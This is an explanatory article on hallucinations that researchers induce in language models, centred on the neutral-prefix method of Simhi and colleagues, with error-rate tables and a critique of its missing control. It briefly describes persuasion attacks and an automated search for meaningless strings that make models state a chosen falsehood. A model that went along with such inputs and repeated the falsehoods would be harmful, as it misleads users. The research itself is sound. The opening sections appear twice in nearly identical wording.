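# Hallucinations induced by neutral prompt prefixes, compared with those that occur naturally

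## What are induced hallucinations, and why do researchers provoke them?

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported. Many hallucinations occur in ordinary use, without anyone trying to produce them. Researchers induce others by changing the prompt or the conditions to make an error more likely, and then study the errors that follow. The change can be very slight. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the national animal of Greenland, and it correctly answered "Polar bear". When they put the sentence "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" before the same question, the model answered "Arctic fox".

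The added sentence contains no false information and has nothing to do with animals. Two other small models made similar errors. Google's Gemma-2-9B correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but called it a pentagon when instructed to be correct and factual. Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Across the models, question sets and wordings in the experiment, only between 3% and 14% of reliably correct answers became wrong. Simhi and colleagues say a main limitation of their work is that naturally occurring hallucinations may have different triggers and properties. This matters in practice because researchers often use induced errors to build and test tools meant to catch natural ones.

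### Prompts, shots and sampling

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. The model continues that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A prefix is any text that comes before the question, and a neutral prefix gives no false information and does not push the model towards any particular answer.

The second Greenland prompt consisted of the instruction, a worked example (who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, with the answer Harper Lee), and the question. Researchers call a worked example a "shot", so this was a one-shot prompt. The shot shows the model the expected format, a short answer with no commentary. The first prompt, which drew "Polar bear", had three shots and no instruction, so the two prompts differed in the number of shots as well as the instruction.

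Both prompts are for closed-book question answering, in which the model gets no documents and has to answer from what it learned in training. Simhi and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two public collections of factual questions with reference answers, and counted any answer that did not match the reference as a hallucination. This rule is workable for answers of a few words, though it would be crude for an essay.

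Two common ways to generate an answer from a model are greedy decoding and sampling. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. A low temperature therefore keeps the output close to the greedy answer but occasionally allows a less probable token.

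*HACK* combines the two methods into one knowledge test. Simhi and colleagues collected one greedy answer and five answers at temperature 0.5 for every question, and treated the model as knowing the fact only if all six were right. They label a hallucination HK+ if the model passed this test on the question, and HK− if all six answers were wrong. "Knowing" here means only that the model repeatedly answers correctly in one fixed format.

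### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, surveyed the datasets that researchers use to test hallucination detectors and sorted them into three groups by provenance, meaning how the false content got there.

- **Natural.** Researchers collect what a model produced while doing its intended task, and look for errors afterwards. Nobody decides in advance which error should occur.
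- **Semi-natural.** The model makes a genuine error, but researchers have altered or selected the conditions to make errors more likely. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the passage a model would need to answer the question. HaluEval-Wild picks out real user queries that are likely to trip a model up.
- **Synthetic.** Researchers create the falsehood directly, or have a model create it on request. HADES alters existing text, and FAVA-Bench inserts controlled factual errors.

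On these definitions, "Arctic fox" is a semi-natural error. Nobody wrote it into the prompt or asked for a wrong answer, and the model produced it under an instruction to be accurate. But the researchers chose that instruction, ran it over thousands of questions the model had already answered correctly, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. The classification depends as much on this selection as on the wording of the instruction. If someone outside the study happened to type a very similar sentence before a question about Greenland and the model answered "Arctic fox", the error would be natural. The wrong answer alone is therefore not enough to classify an error, because the categories describe how the examples in a dataset were collected.

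Belikova and Rykov describe drawbacks to each kind of error. Natural errors come closest to what happens in deployment, but they are hard to control, and their rates and forms vary a good deal between models and settings. Semi-natural collections contain too many of the failures favoured by the conditions researchers set up, so they can't safely be treated as an unbiased sample of the task. Synthetic errors can carry traces of the procedure that made them.

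### Reasons for provoking errors

The simplest reason to induce hallucinations is that collecting natural ones can require checking many responses. For one set of experiments, Simhi and colleagues wanted 1,000 examples each of HK+ errors, HK− errors and correct answers. At an error rate of 3%, the low end of the rates in *HACK*, collecting 1,000 errors would mean checking about 33,300 responses.

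Checking responses by hand is slow. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) recruited thirty labelers to judge 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general queries. Three labelers judged each response, using a search engine to look up relevant information. In 15,000 judgements, they found 977 hallucinated responses, or 19.5% of the 5,000. Li and colleagues had also selected the queries to make errors more likely. From a pool of 52,000, they kept the 5,000 for which three ChatGPT answers were least similar, because disagreement between answers tends to go with error. At a hallucination rate of 3%, collecting 1,000 hallucinated responses with the same threefold checking would take about 100,000 judgements.

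Companies face the same shortage. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, worked with 468 pairs of source and generated text from the production systems of the travel company Expedia. The pairs contained too few hallucinations to test a detector, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. In one, a booking total of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars became 899.50.

But how rare natural hallucinations are depends on the model, the task and what counts as an error. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 exchanges from real chats held in 2023. At that rate, about 3,200 responses would be enough to collect 1,000 hallucinations.

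Errors are also uncommon with neutral prefixes. Gemma-2-9B passed the knowledge test on 16,097 TriviaQA questions, but it answered 3.73% of them (about 600) wrong after prefixes written to resemble real requests for help. These errors are easy to label because every question comes with a reference answer, so a program can check the model's answers without anyone reading them. A researcher who already has many questions with short, settled answers can therefore tolerate a low error rate.

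A second reason to provoke hallucinations is that it lets researchers control the conditions. In a log of real chats, the topic, the phrasing, the earlier turns and often the model all change from one exchange to the next. An experimenter can put the same questions to the same model under different kinds of prefix. For example, of the Natural Questions items it knew, Llama-3.1-8B got 10.59% wrong after the realistic requests and 13.91% wrong after a story about a weak student who needs only half marks. The pool of questions was the same, so harder questions cannot explain the difference.

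The third reason is that a single wrong answer does not show whether the model could have given the right one. This reason seems to me to have the strongest logic, though a log-based study could partly address the problem.

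## What are induced hallucinations, and why do researchers provoke them?

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported. Many hallucinations arise in ordinary use, but researchers induce others by changing the prompt or the conditions to make an error more likely, and then study the errors that follow. The change can be very slight. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the national animal of Greenland, and it correctly answered "Polar bear". When they put the sentence "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" before the same question, it answered "Arctic fox".

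The added sentence contains no false information and has nothing to do with animals. Two other small models made similar errors. Google's Gemma-2-9B correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but called it a pentagon when instructed to be correct and factual. Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Across the models, question sets and wordings in the experiment, between 3% and 14% of reliably correct answers became wrong. Simhi and colleagues say a main limitation of their work is that natural hallucinations may have different triggers and properties. This matters because researchers use induced errors to build and test the tools that should catch natural ones.

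### Prompts, shots and sampling

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. The model continues that text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A prefix is the part of the prompt that comes before the question, and a neutral prefix gives no false information and does not push the model towards any particular answer.

The second Greenland prompt had three parts: the instruction, a worked example (who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, with the answer Harper Lee), and the question. The example shows that the answer should be short, with no commentary. Researchers call a worked example a "shot", so this was a one-shot prompt. The first prompt, which produced "Polar bear", had three shots and no instruction, so the two prompts differed by somewhat more than the added sentence.

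Both prompts are examples of closed-book question answering, in which the model gets no documents and has to answer from what it learned in training. Simhi and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two public collections of factual questions with reference answers, and counted any answer that did not match the reference as a hallucination. This rule is workable for answers of a few words, though it would not be for an essay.

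Two common ways to generate an answer from a model are greedy decoding and sampling. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Sampling at a low temperature therefore stays close to the greedy answer but occasionally picks a less probable token.

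In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues test whether a model knows a fact by collecting one greedy answer and five answers sampled at temperature 0.5 to the same question. They treat the model as knowing the fact only if all six answers are correct. They label a hallucination HK+ if the model passed this test on the question, and HK− if all six answers were wrong. "Knowing" here means only that the model repeatedly answers correctly in one fixed format.

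### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, surveyed the datasets researchers use to test hallucination detectors and sorted them by how the false content got there. In a natural dataset, researchers collect what a model produced while doing its intended task and look for errors afterwards. In a semi-natural one, the model still makes a genuine error, but researchers have altered or selected the conditions to make errors more likely. For PsiloQA, for example, they withheld the passage a model would need to answer the question, and for HaluEval-Wild they selected real user queries that are likely to cause errors. In a synthetic dataset, researchers create the falsehood directly or have a model create it on request. HADES contains altered versions of existing text, and FAVA-Bench contains text with controlled factual errors inserted.

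On these definitions, "Arctic fox" is a semi-natural error. Nobody wrote it into the prompt or asked for a wrong answer, and the model had been instructed to be accurate. But the researchers chose that instruction, ran instructions like it over thousands of questions the model had already answered correctly, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. This selection matters as much as the wording. If a member of the public typed a very similar sentence before a question about Greenland and the model answered "Arctic fox", the error would be natural. Provenance describes how someone assembled a dataset, so it can't be determined from the wrong answer alone.

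Each kind has drawbacks, according to Belikova and Rykov. Natural errors are closest to what happens in deployment, but they are hard to control, and their rates and forms can vary considerably between models and settings. Semi-natural collections overrepresent whatever failures the arranged condition favours, so they cannot serve as an unbiased sample of the task. Synthetic errors can carry traces of the procedure that made them.

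### Reasons for provoking errors

The most obvious reason to induce hallucinations is that collecting natural ones takes a lot of checking. For one set of experiments, Simhi and colleagues wanted 1,000 examples each of HK+ errors, HK− errors and correct answers. If 3% of a model's responses contain an error, which is the low end of the rates in *HACK*, collecting 1,000 errors means checking about 33,300 responses (1,000 ÷ 0.03).

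Checking responses by hand is slow. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) recruited thirty labelers to judge 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general queries. Three people judged each response, using a search engine to look things up. Their 15,000 judgements identified 977 hallucinated responses, or 19.5%, even though the queries had been selected to make hallucinations more likely. From a pool of 52,000 queries, Li and colleagues kept the 5,000 for which three separate ChatGPT answers were least alike, because answers that disagree are more likely to be wrong. If only 3% of responses were hallucinated, finding 1,000 of them would take about 100,000 judgements, with three judgements per response.

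Companies run into the same shortage. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had 468 pairs of source and generated text from production systems at the travel company Expedia, but too few contained hallucinations to test a detector, so they had GPT-4o write some. In one, GPT-4o changed a booking total from 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50. Hallucinations are more common in some settings. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, found them in 31.4% of 800 exchanges from real chats in 2023. At that rate, some 3,200 responses would be enough to collect about 1,000 hallucinations.

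Neutral prefixes also produce few errors. Gemma-2-9B passed the knowledge test on 16,097 TriviaQA questions, and it answered 3.73% of these, about 600, incorrectly after prefixes that imitate realistic requests. Labelling the answers takes little work, however, because every question comes with a reference answer that a program can compare with the response, so nobody has to read 16,000 responses. A researcher who has many questions with short, settled answers can therefore accept a low error rate.

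Provoking errors also lets researchers control the conditions. In logs of real chats, the topic, phrasing, earlier turns and often the model change between exchanges. In an experiment, researchers can put the same questions to the same model under different kinds of prefix. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 10.59% of the Natural Questions items it was otherwise able to answer after the realistic requests, and 13.91% after a story about a weak student who needs only half marks. Both figures come from the same pool of questions, so harder questions cannot explain the difference.

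A chat log also doesn't show whether the model knows the right answer. Suppose a log contains the claim that Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox. The model may never have learned the right answer in training, or it may answer "polar bear" nearly every time anyone asks. A model that lacks the fact needs an outside source or should decline to answer, while a model that has it may respond to a better prompt or to an adjustment of its internal activations. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, the forerunner of *HACK*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest remedy, an extra instruction to be entirely factual and precise. It corrected between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and the setting, and never more than 3.2% of HK− errors. Part of that gap comes from the selection of questions, since a question counts as HK+ only if the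 model answers it correctly under some prompt. Even so, researchers who pool the two kinds of error will misjudge how well a remedy can work.

Researchers can tell the two apart by asking the same question twice, once in the standard format and once after the prefix. They could do the same with a logged question by putting it to the model again, if the model is still available and the question has an answer that can be right or wrong, which much ordinary conversation does not.

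### Other ways of inducing errors

The most direct way to induce a hallucination is to ask a model for a falsehood. Besides its human-labelled responses, HaluEval contains 30,000 samples that ChatGPT wrote on request, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For question answering, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage, a question and the right answer, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The instruction demonstrates four types of error, including contradicting the passage and answering at the wrong level of detail. In one demonstration, U.S. Highway 60 leads to a scenic byway in Kentucky according to the passage, but the false answer is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each item and then picked the more plausible one.

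This method takes little time and few resources, and researchers still use the result. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, draws on HaluEval's question-answering items but hides the ready-made false answer from the model under test and uses it only in scoring. However, a model that writes "Highway 70" under this method has made no mistake, because it has the right answer in its prompt and is following instructions. Ren and colleagues, who reserve the phrase "deliberately induced" for this method, object that it is far from how people use language models, so the errors are bound to differ from those in real conversations. Belikova and Rykov call such errors synthetic.

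A subtler method is to ask for something that cannot be done. Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, told six models that he wanted to develop a scientific prediction method by fusing the periodic table with tarot cards, and asked where to start on the theory. DeepSeek's model assigned cards to elements, with The Fool as hydrogen. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the fusion was problematic because science does not recognise tarot's mechanisms. A control prompt of almost the same length (29 tokens against 30) asked only for the similarities and differences between the two subjects. OpenAI's o3 model then scored the replies for factual inconsistencies, unwarranted connections and logical leaps, from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation). In the examples Sato prints, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2 or 3, GPT-4o 7 and DeepSeek-R1 9. Replies to the control prompt scored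 significantly lower than replies to the fused one.

The samples are very small. Each model's fifteen scores come from three replies, which o3 scored five times each, and o3 was itself one of the six models tested. Even with more replies, the score would only measure how speculative a reply is, because no reference answer exists for a theory of tarot chemistry. A model that plays along with an odd request may speculate without getting any fact wrong. Researchers also cannot check beforehand whether the model knew the right answer.

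Persuasion experiments do make that check, as the neutral-prefix method later did. In *The Earth is Flat because…*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) first asked a model a factual question and continued only if it answered correctly. They then argued for a wrong answer for up to four turns, using messages written by GPT-4. When the question was who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale, the messages argued for Noah instead of Jonah. One appealed to marine palaeontology, and another came from a supposed scholar of Hebrew, Aramaic and Greek. After each turn, they asked the original question again outside the recorded conversation, because a model may agree with a user in its reply but still choose the right answer when asked separately. GPT-4 ended up with a wrong answer on 20.7% of the questions it had first answered correctly, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama-2-7B-chat on 78.2%.

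Newer models vary just as widely. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) repeated the design with six of them. On yes-or-no factual questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0 out of 100 for resistance to persuasion and Llama 3.2-3B scored 4.3. Reasoning models can also be persuaded. In a transcript from *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resisted at first, then declared the Earth flat after the user made the argument a matter of personal trust.

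Persuasion therefore produces many errors on known facts, but the experimenter supplies the falsehood. When a model answers "Noah" after several messages insisting on Noah, it may have failed to use what it learned in training, weighed the new claims and accepted them, or simply deferred to the user. Such experiments are good evidence about susceptibility to misinformation, but weaker evidence about why a model would make errors when nobody has misled it.

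Nonsense prompts give the experimenter even more control. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) chose a false statement in advance, such as that Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election, and used a program to search for input text that would make a model output it. One version of the program changed a few tokens of an ordinary question, and the other started from random tokens and found strings that are meaningless to people. The meaningless strings produced the chosen falsehood in 80.77% of attempts on Vicuna-7B, an open model, and 30.77% on LLaMA2-7B-chat. Yao and colleagues conclude that hallucinations may be another form of adversarial example, an input tuned to make a model fail. That may be true of the errors they produced, but people do not type such strings by accident, so the success rates give little idea of how often a model errs in normal use.

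### Why a harmless prefix

Simhi and colleagues first built on this earlier work in a 2024 paper that ordered four kinds of prompt by severity, from truthful instructions to "snowballing", where the worked examples contain wrong answers. With snowballing, models gave wrong answers to up to 23.5% of the questions they otherwise knew how to answer. Even with the truthful instructions, they got between 4% and 12% wrong. Simhi and colleagues take this to mean that flawed prompts are not the only cause of errors on known facts. *HACK* moves away from the earlier work by dropping snowballing and adding the realistic requests. But it keeps the story about the weak student, which contains deliberate typos and hints that a poor performance is acceptable, so the word "neutral" fits some of its prompts better than others.

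A harmless prefix avoids the weaknesses of the other methods. It does not ask for a false answer, so a false answer is a real failure. It leaves the question unchanged, so the reference answer still applies, which was not possible for tarot chemistry. It gives the model no falsehood to copy or defer to, and the experimenter does not choose which wrong answer will appear; the model came up with the Arctic fox itself. Requests for help and reminders to be accurate are also common in real prompts, unlike random tokens or four turns of arguing for Noah.

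Hallucinations that follow a neutral prefix are less frequent and harder to explain. When the prompt includes a speech about Noah, the source of the answer "Noah" is plain, but nothing in a prompt that asks for accuracy accounts for the fox. The researcher has to find out whether the request contributed to the answer or whether some other change to the prompt would have had the same effect.

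## How does the neutral-prefix method work, step by step?

Simhi and colleagues run the method on one model at a time. They first test what the model knows, then ask it a second round of questions with a prefix, and finally label the new answers. The choices they make about sampling, wording and scoring at each step affect how many errors the method produces and of what kind.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) developed the procedure in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, where they tried to correct hallucinations by adding vectors to a model's internal activations. This is unlikely to work if the model never learned the right answer, so they needed a collection of errors on facts the model did know. They called their method for collecting these errors WACK, for "Wrong Answer despite having Correct Knowledge".

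The first version, from April 2024, used a much less gentle prompt than later versions. Simhi and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.8 and treated the model as knowing the fact if at least four were right. They then showed the model three worked examples with false answers, each introduced by the words "wrong answer", and ended the prompt with a new question and the same two words. Asked which colour lies between red and yellow, Llama-2-7B answered "Green". A model that gives a wrong answer to this prompt is arguably following instructions, so it is a stretch to call the error a hallucination.

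They also labeled these cases without reading what the model wrote. They ranked the tokens in the vocabulary by probability and compared the average rank of the correct answer's tokens after false examples with their average rank after true ones. They counted a hallucination if the rank worsened by at least one place and the model had answered correctly after the true examples. However, they also found that a model's preference between two answers is a poor guide to which one it will write.

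By October 2024, Simhi and colleagues had removed the words "wrong answer", switched to scoring the text the model produces, and tightened the knowledge test. *HACK* uses this later version, and its error rates for three of its four prompt settings match the 2024 counts exactly.

### Step 1: the knowledge test

Simhi and colleagues drew 30,000 random questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and kept those with a reference answer of at most five tokens. From Natural Questions, they also removed questions with no answer or more than one. For a separate dataset, they had Mistral-7B write a false answer to every question, and they apparently dropped the questions where the supposedly false answer contained the true one. This left 24,001 questions from TriviaQA and 22,886 from Natural Questions.

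The model then answers every question six times (one greedy answer, five sampled), using at most five tokens each time. The prompt opens with three worked examples from a list of twenty very easy ones, such as the capital of France or the number of sides of a hexagon. An answer is correct if it matches the reference exactly, which in practice seems to mean that it contains the reference. For example, Simhi and colleagues accepted "A bird" from Mistral where the reference was "Bird".

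One of the TriviaQA questions asks for the technical term for a solid with five flat faces. Gemma-2-9B answered "pentahedron" all six times, so this question went on to the next step. The full results, from Simhi and colleagues in *HACK*, were:

| Model | Question set | All six right | Mixed | None right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% (15,829) | 3.4% (816) | 30.6% (7,356) |
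| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% (7,038) | 4.8% (1,109) | 64.4% (14,739) |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% (16,097) | 3.8% (913) | 29.1% (6,991) |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% (7,904) | 5.3% (1,220) | 60.1% (13,762) |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 64.6% (15,493) | 3.6% (858) | 31.8% (7,650) |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 31.1% (7,108) | 4.7% (1,089) | 64.2% (14,689) |

Simhi and colleagues discard the questions with mixed results. If a model is right three times out of six and then errs, the error could come from insufficient knowledge or from a failure to use the knowledge it has, and they could not tell which. This removes few questions, but it may still affect the results, because a change of prompt probably matters most for questions the model gets right only some of the time.

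The HK− errors come from questions the model never answered correctly. For example, when asked without a prefix for Manchester United's longest-serving captain, Gemma named Roy Keane instead of Bryan Robson. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can know a fact and still consistently fail to produce it, so some HK− questions may be mislabelled.

Requiring six right answers out of six is also a little weaker than it sounds. Suppose an answer depends on a single token, and the model gives the right token a probability of 72% and one rival 28%. At a temperature of 0.5, the right token's probability rises to about 87%, so the chance of drawing it five times in a row is 0.87⁵, or roughly a half. The sixth answer, which is decoded greedily, is also right. A question can therefore pass even if the right answer is less than three times as probable as the wrong one. There can't be very many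 such questions, because about half of them would give mixed results, and few questions did.

### Step 2: adding a prefix

The new prompt contains a prefix, one worked example instead of three, and the question. For the question about the solid, Gemma received the instruction "Offer information that is fully correct and factual", an example about the first president of the United States, and then the question in its original wording. *HACK* takes its prefixes from four settings, and the 2024 work used one other kind of prompt.

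The ten prompts in the **Truthful** setting all ask for accuracy. Simhi and colleagues started from the sentence "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise" and had ChatGPT 3.5 write ten paraphrases, such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact." The 2024 work used the same starting sentence as a remedy, with the words "regardless of any issues in the text" added, and it corrected far more HK+ errors than HK− errors. A request for accuracy is therefore unlikely to mislead models through its meaning.

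**Persona.** The persona here belongs to the person asking, not to the model as in many persona prompts. Simhi and colleagues chose ten characters from a large published collection and had ChatGPT 3.5 rewrite a polite request for help with "very hard questions" in each one's voice. One begins "Crikey, these are some tough nuts to crack", and others imitate a nervous grandmother and a bartender. All ten describe the questions as difficult in some way, which is mostly untrue of questions the model has just answered correctly six times.

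The **Alice-Bob** setting is a single text of about a hundred words that tells the story of a weak student. Alice and Bob are taking a test of four hard questions, Alice is the smarter of the two, and they need only two right answers to pass. Alice will ask the questions and Bob "will try his best". The text contains deliberate errors, such as "acheive", and the advice that it is "better to guss then to not answer at all". Simhi and colleagues took the idea from experiments with persuasion and with degraded prompts, but the story doesn't favour any particular wrong answer.

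**Realistic.** *HACK* adds this setting because the other three may not look natural. It contains 56 prompts in seven groups. Three are short requests, such as "Please help me with the next questions!" A fourth is a longer plea from a pupil with a school project. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) wrote the fourth for *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* as a companion to Alice-Bob, with a student theme but no spelling mistakes. They chose their prompts before running the experiments and report that many prompts produced HK+ errors in early trials, so they do not seem to have needed to search for wordings that worked.

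Another of the 56 is a list of instructions written with GPT-4o, following common advice on prompting. It calls the model "a knowledgeable assistant" and tells it to rely on verifiable facts and not to speculate. Fifty more are automatic paraphrases of that list. The last one is the Alice-Bob story, including its typos.

Including Alice-Bob in the realistic setting is awkward, because *HACK* elsewhere presents Alice-Bob as a setting that subtly pressures the model to answer wrongly, and the realistic setting as a check under more natural conditions. How much this matters depends on the experiment. For the error rates, Simhi and colleagues used only ten of the 56 prompts and do not say which. If they chose at random, there is about an 18% chance that Alice-Bob was among them. About nine of the ten would then be the GPT-4o instructions or paraphrases of them, so the "realistic" rates would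 mostly measure errors under another set of instructions to be factual, and only rarely errors when a person asks for help. For the experiments on certainty, they used all 56 prompts and averaged over the seven groups, which gives the Alice-Bob story a seventh of the weight.

The **snowballing** setting appears only in the 2024 work and is not neutral. It has no prefix, and its three worked examples contain false answers, which Simhi and colleagues took from a list of twenty that ChatGPT 3.5 helped them write. According to these answers, the Second World War ended in 1939, the smallest prime number is 1, and the element with the symbol H is helium. At least one is barely false, since it gives the speed of light as 300,000 kilometres per second. Gemma named "Labor day" as the American holiday on the first Monday in September after true examples, but named Independence Day after false ones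 like these.

The aim was to imitate conversations that already contain a mistake, made by the user or by the model in an earlier reply. Snowballing is a useful comparison here, and it is better controlled in one respect, because the original and changed prompts both contain three worked examples that differ only in whether they are true.

### Step 3: labelling the new answer

The model now answers once with greedy decoding, again in at most five tokens. If those tokens contain the reference answer, Simhi and colleagues label the case factually correct, and otherwise HK+. Gemma's new answer about the solid was "pentagon", which does not contain "pentahedron", so they counted the question among Gemma's HK+ errors for the truthful setting.

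A question needs six right answers to count as known, but a single wrong answer is enough to make it HK+. Because that answer comes from greedy decoding, the same prompt should produce it again. However, it could be only slightly more probable than the right answer, in which case sampling after the prefix might often return "pentahedron".

### How often the answers turn wrong

For each setting, the HK+ rate is the share of known questions answered wrongly in step 3. The first four columns of rates below are from *HACK*. The snowballing rates are calculated from counts that Simhi and colleagues published in 2024.

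| Model | Question set | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob | Snowballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 3.73% | 3.97% | 4.05% | 4.22% | 15.92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 5.21% | 5.32% | 4.85% | 6.18% | 10.58% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 4.94% | 4.94% | 5.93% | 6.38% | 18.34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 7.07% | 8.24% | 8.97% | 8.98% | 23.52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 10.59% | 11.86% | 12.57% | 13.91% | 15.69% |
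| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 9.16% | 9.67% | 12.52% | 12.32% | 21.75% |

Simhi and colleagues report an average of about 10% for each model, which is higher than these figures support. Across the first four settings and both question sets, the rates average 6.2% for Gemma, 8.2% for Mistral and 8.8% for Llama.

Among those four settings, the prefix makes only a modest difference. Alice-Bob has the highest rate in five of the six rows, and the realistic prompts have the lowest or joint lowest in five, but rates within a row never differ by more than 3.4 percentage points. The questions matter more. For every model in each of these settings, the rate on Natural Questions is about double the rate on TriviaQA, or more.

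The false examples used in snowballing have a much larger effect on every model except Llama. On TriviaQA, Gemma made four times as many errors after snowballing as after an instruction to be truthful. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 15.69% of known questions wrongly after three false examples, but it already got 11.86% wrong when told to be accurate. Most of the errors that snowballing appears to induce in Llama there may therefore have little to do with the false examples.

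All these rates exclude the questions that the model failed or answered inconsistently in the knowledge test. On TriviaQA, Llama gave 842 wrong answers after the truthful prefixes, which is 5.3% of the 15,829 questions it knew but 3.5% of all 24,001. On Natural Questions, its 835 errors are 11.9% of the questions it knew but 3.6% of all 22,886. The large gap between the two question sets therefore almost disappears when every question is counted. The same is true of Gemma, at 2.7% on TriviaQA and 2.8% on Natural Questions, and of Mistral, at 3.2% and 3.0%. A model's knowledge seems more fragile on Natural Questions, but it knows less than half as many of the answers there.

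HK+ errors are also a small part of the full question sets. Llama failed all six attempts on 7,356 TriviaQA questions, nearly nine times the 842 that turned wrong after a truthful prefix. On Natural Questions the ratio is almost eighteen to one. Testing the model on the whole set would therefore mostly collect errors on facts it does not appear to know. The 842 HK+ errors are also about as numerous as the 816 questions with mixed results, so questions that barely passed the knowledge test could account for many of them.

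### Adapting the method to chat models

The models in these tables are base models, which learned to continue text but had no further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. They were not specifically trained to treat "Please help me with the next questions!" as a request. People mostly use chat models, which do have that further training.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues extended the method to chat versions of the same three models. They started from 70,000 questions instead of 30,000 and allowed ten tokens for an answer. They also formatted the worked examples as a conversation and began the model's reply with "The answer is", which improved performance. They then added the prefixes to up to 20,000 of the questions each model knew. *HACK* uses the same adaptations in its experiments on certainty.

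Exact matching worked less well here because the chat models sometimes gave no answer, or gave a correct one in slightly different words, and the program counted both as hallucinations. Simhi and colleagues therefore filtered out any apparent error that contained a synonym of the reference answer, differed from it by only a letter or two, shared more than half of its word stems, or consisted of its first word. They also removed replies that began "The answer is not".

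These filters removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent hallucinations. Simhi and colleagues call the criteria very harsh, so some discarded cases were probably real errors. The rates for base models come from the simpler procedure without these filters, so they may be somewhat too high, although a small manual check in *HACK* found exact matching too strict in only one of forty cases. The filtered sets were meant to show that certain errors exist, and they are less suited to estimating how often chat models make them.

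## Does the prefix cause the wrong answer?

In the abstract of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues write that a "seemingly trivial perturbation" causes a model to hallucinate on a question it can consistently answer correctly. The word "induce" also implies that the perturbation is the cause. This is partly right. Greedy decoding should return the same answer to the same prompt, so when Llama switches from "Polar bear" to "Arctic fox", some difference between the two prompts must be responsible. But the prefix is not the only difference, and some questions can pass the knowledge test even if the model gets them right only most of the time. The prefix may therefore account for much less than the 3% to 14% of errors in *HACK*.

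### The missing control

The prompt with the prefix also has two fewer worked examples than the knowledge test. With fewer examples, the model has less to go on about the kind of answer the prompt calls for, so some answers could change for that reason alone. Separating the two effects takes four conditions, and *HACK* has results for only two of them:

| | No prefix | Neutral prefix |
|---|---|---|
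| Three worked examples | None wrong, because of how the questions were selected | No result |
| One worked example | No result | 3.73% to 13.91% wrong |

Simhi and colleagues don't report a run with one worked example and no prefix, either in *HACK* and its appendices or in their 2024 paper. Their instructions in a public copy of the 2024 paper's code explain how to build datasets with false worked examples or with the Alice-Bob story, but don't mention such a run. The researchers may have tried one without publishing it.

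In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues use the truthful setting to establish the "baseline prevalence" of HK+ errors. This is a reasonable baseline for comparing prefixes, but it can't show how many errors would occur without one, because the truthful setting also has a prefix.

Llama got 842 known TriviaQA questions wrong after a truthful instruction. A control with one worked example and no prefix would show roughly how many of these errors the instruction caused. If Llama also got 800 known questions wrong in the control, the instruction would add almost nothing to the total, and "induced by the prefix" would misdescribe most of the errors. If it got only 80 wrong, the prefix would be responsible for nearly all of them.

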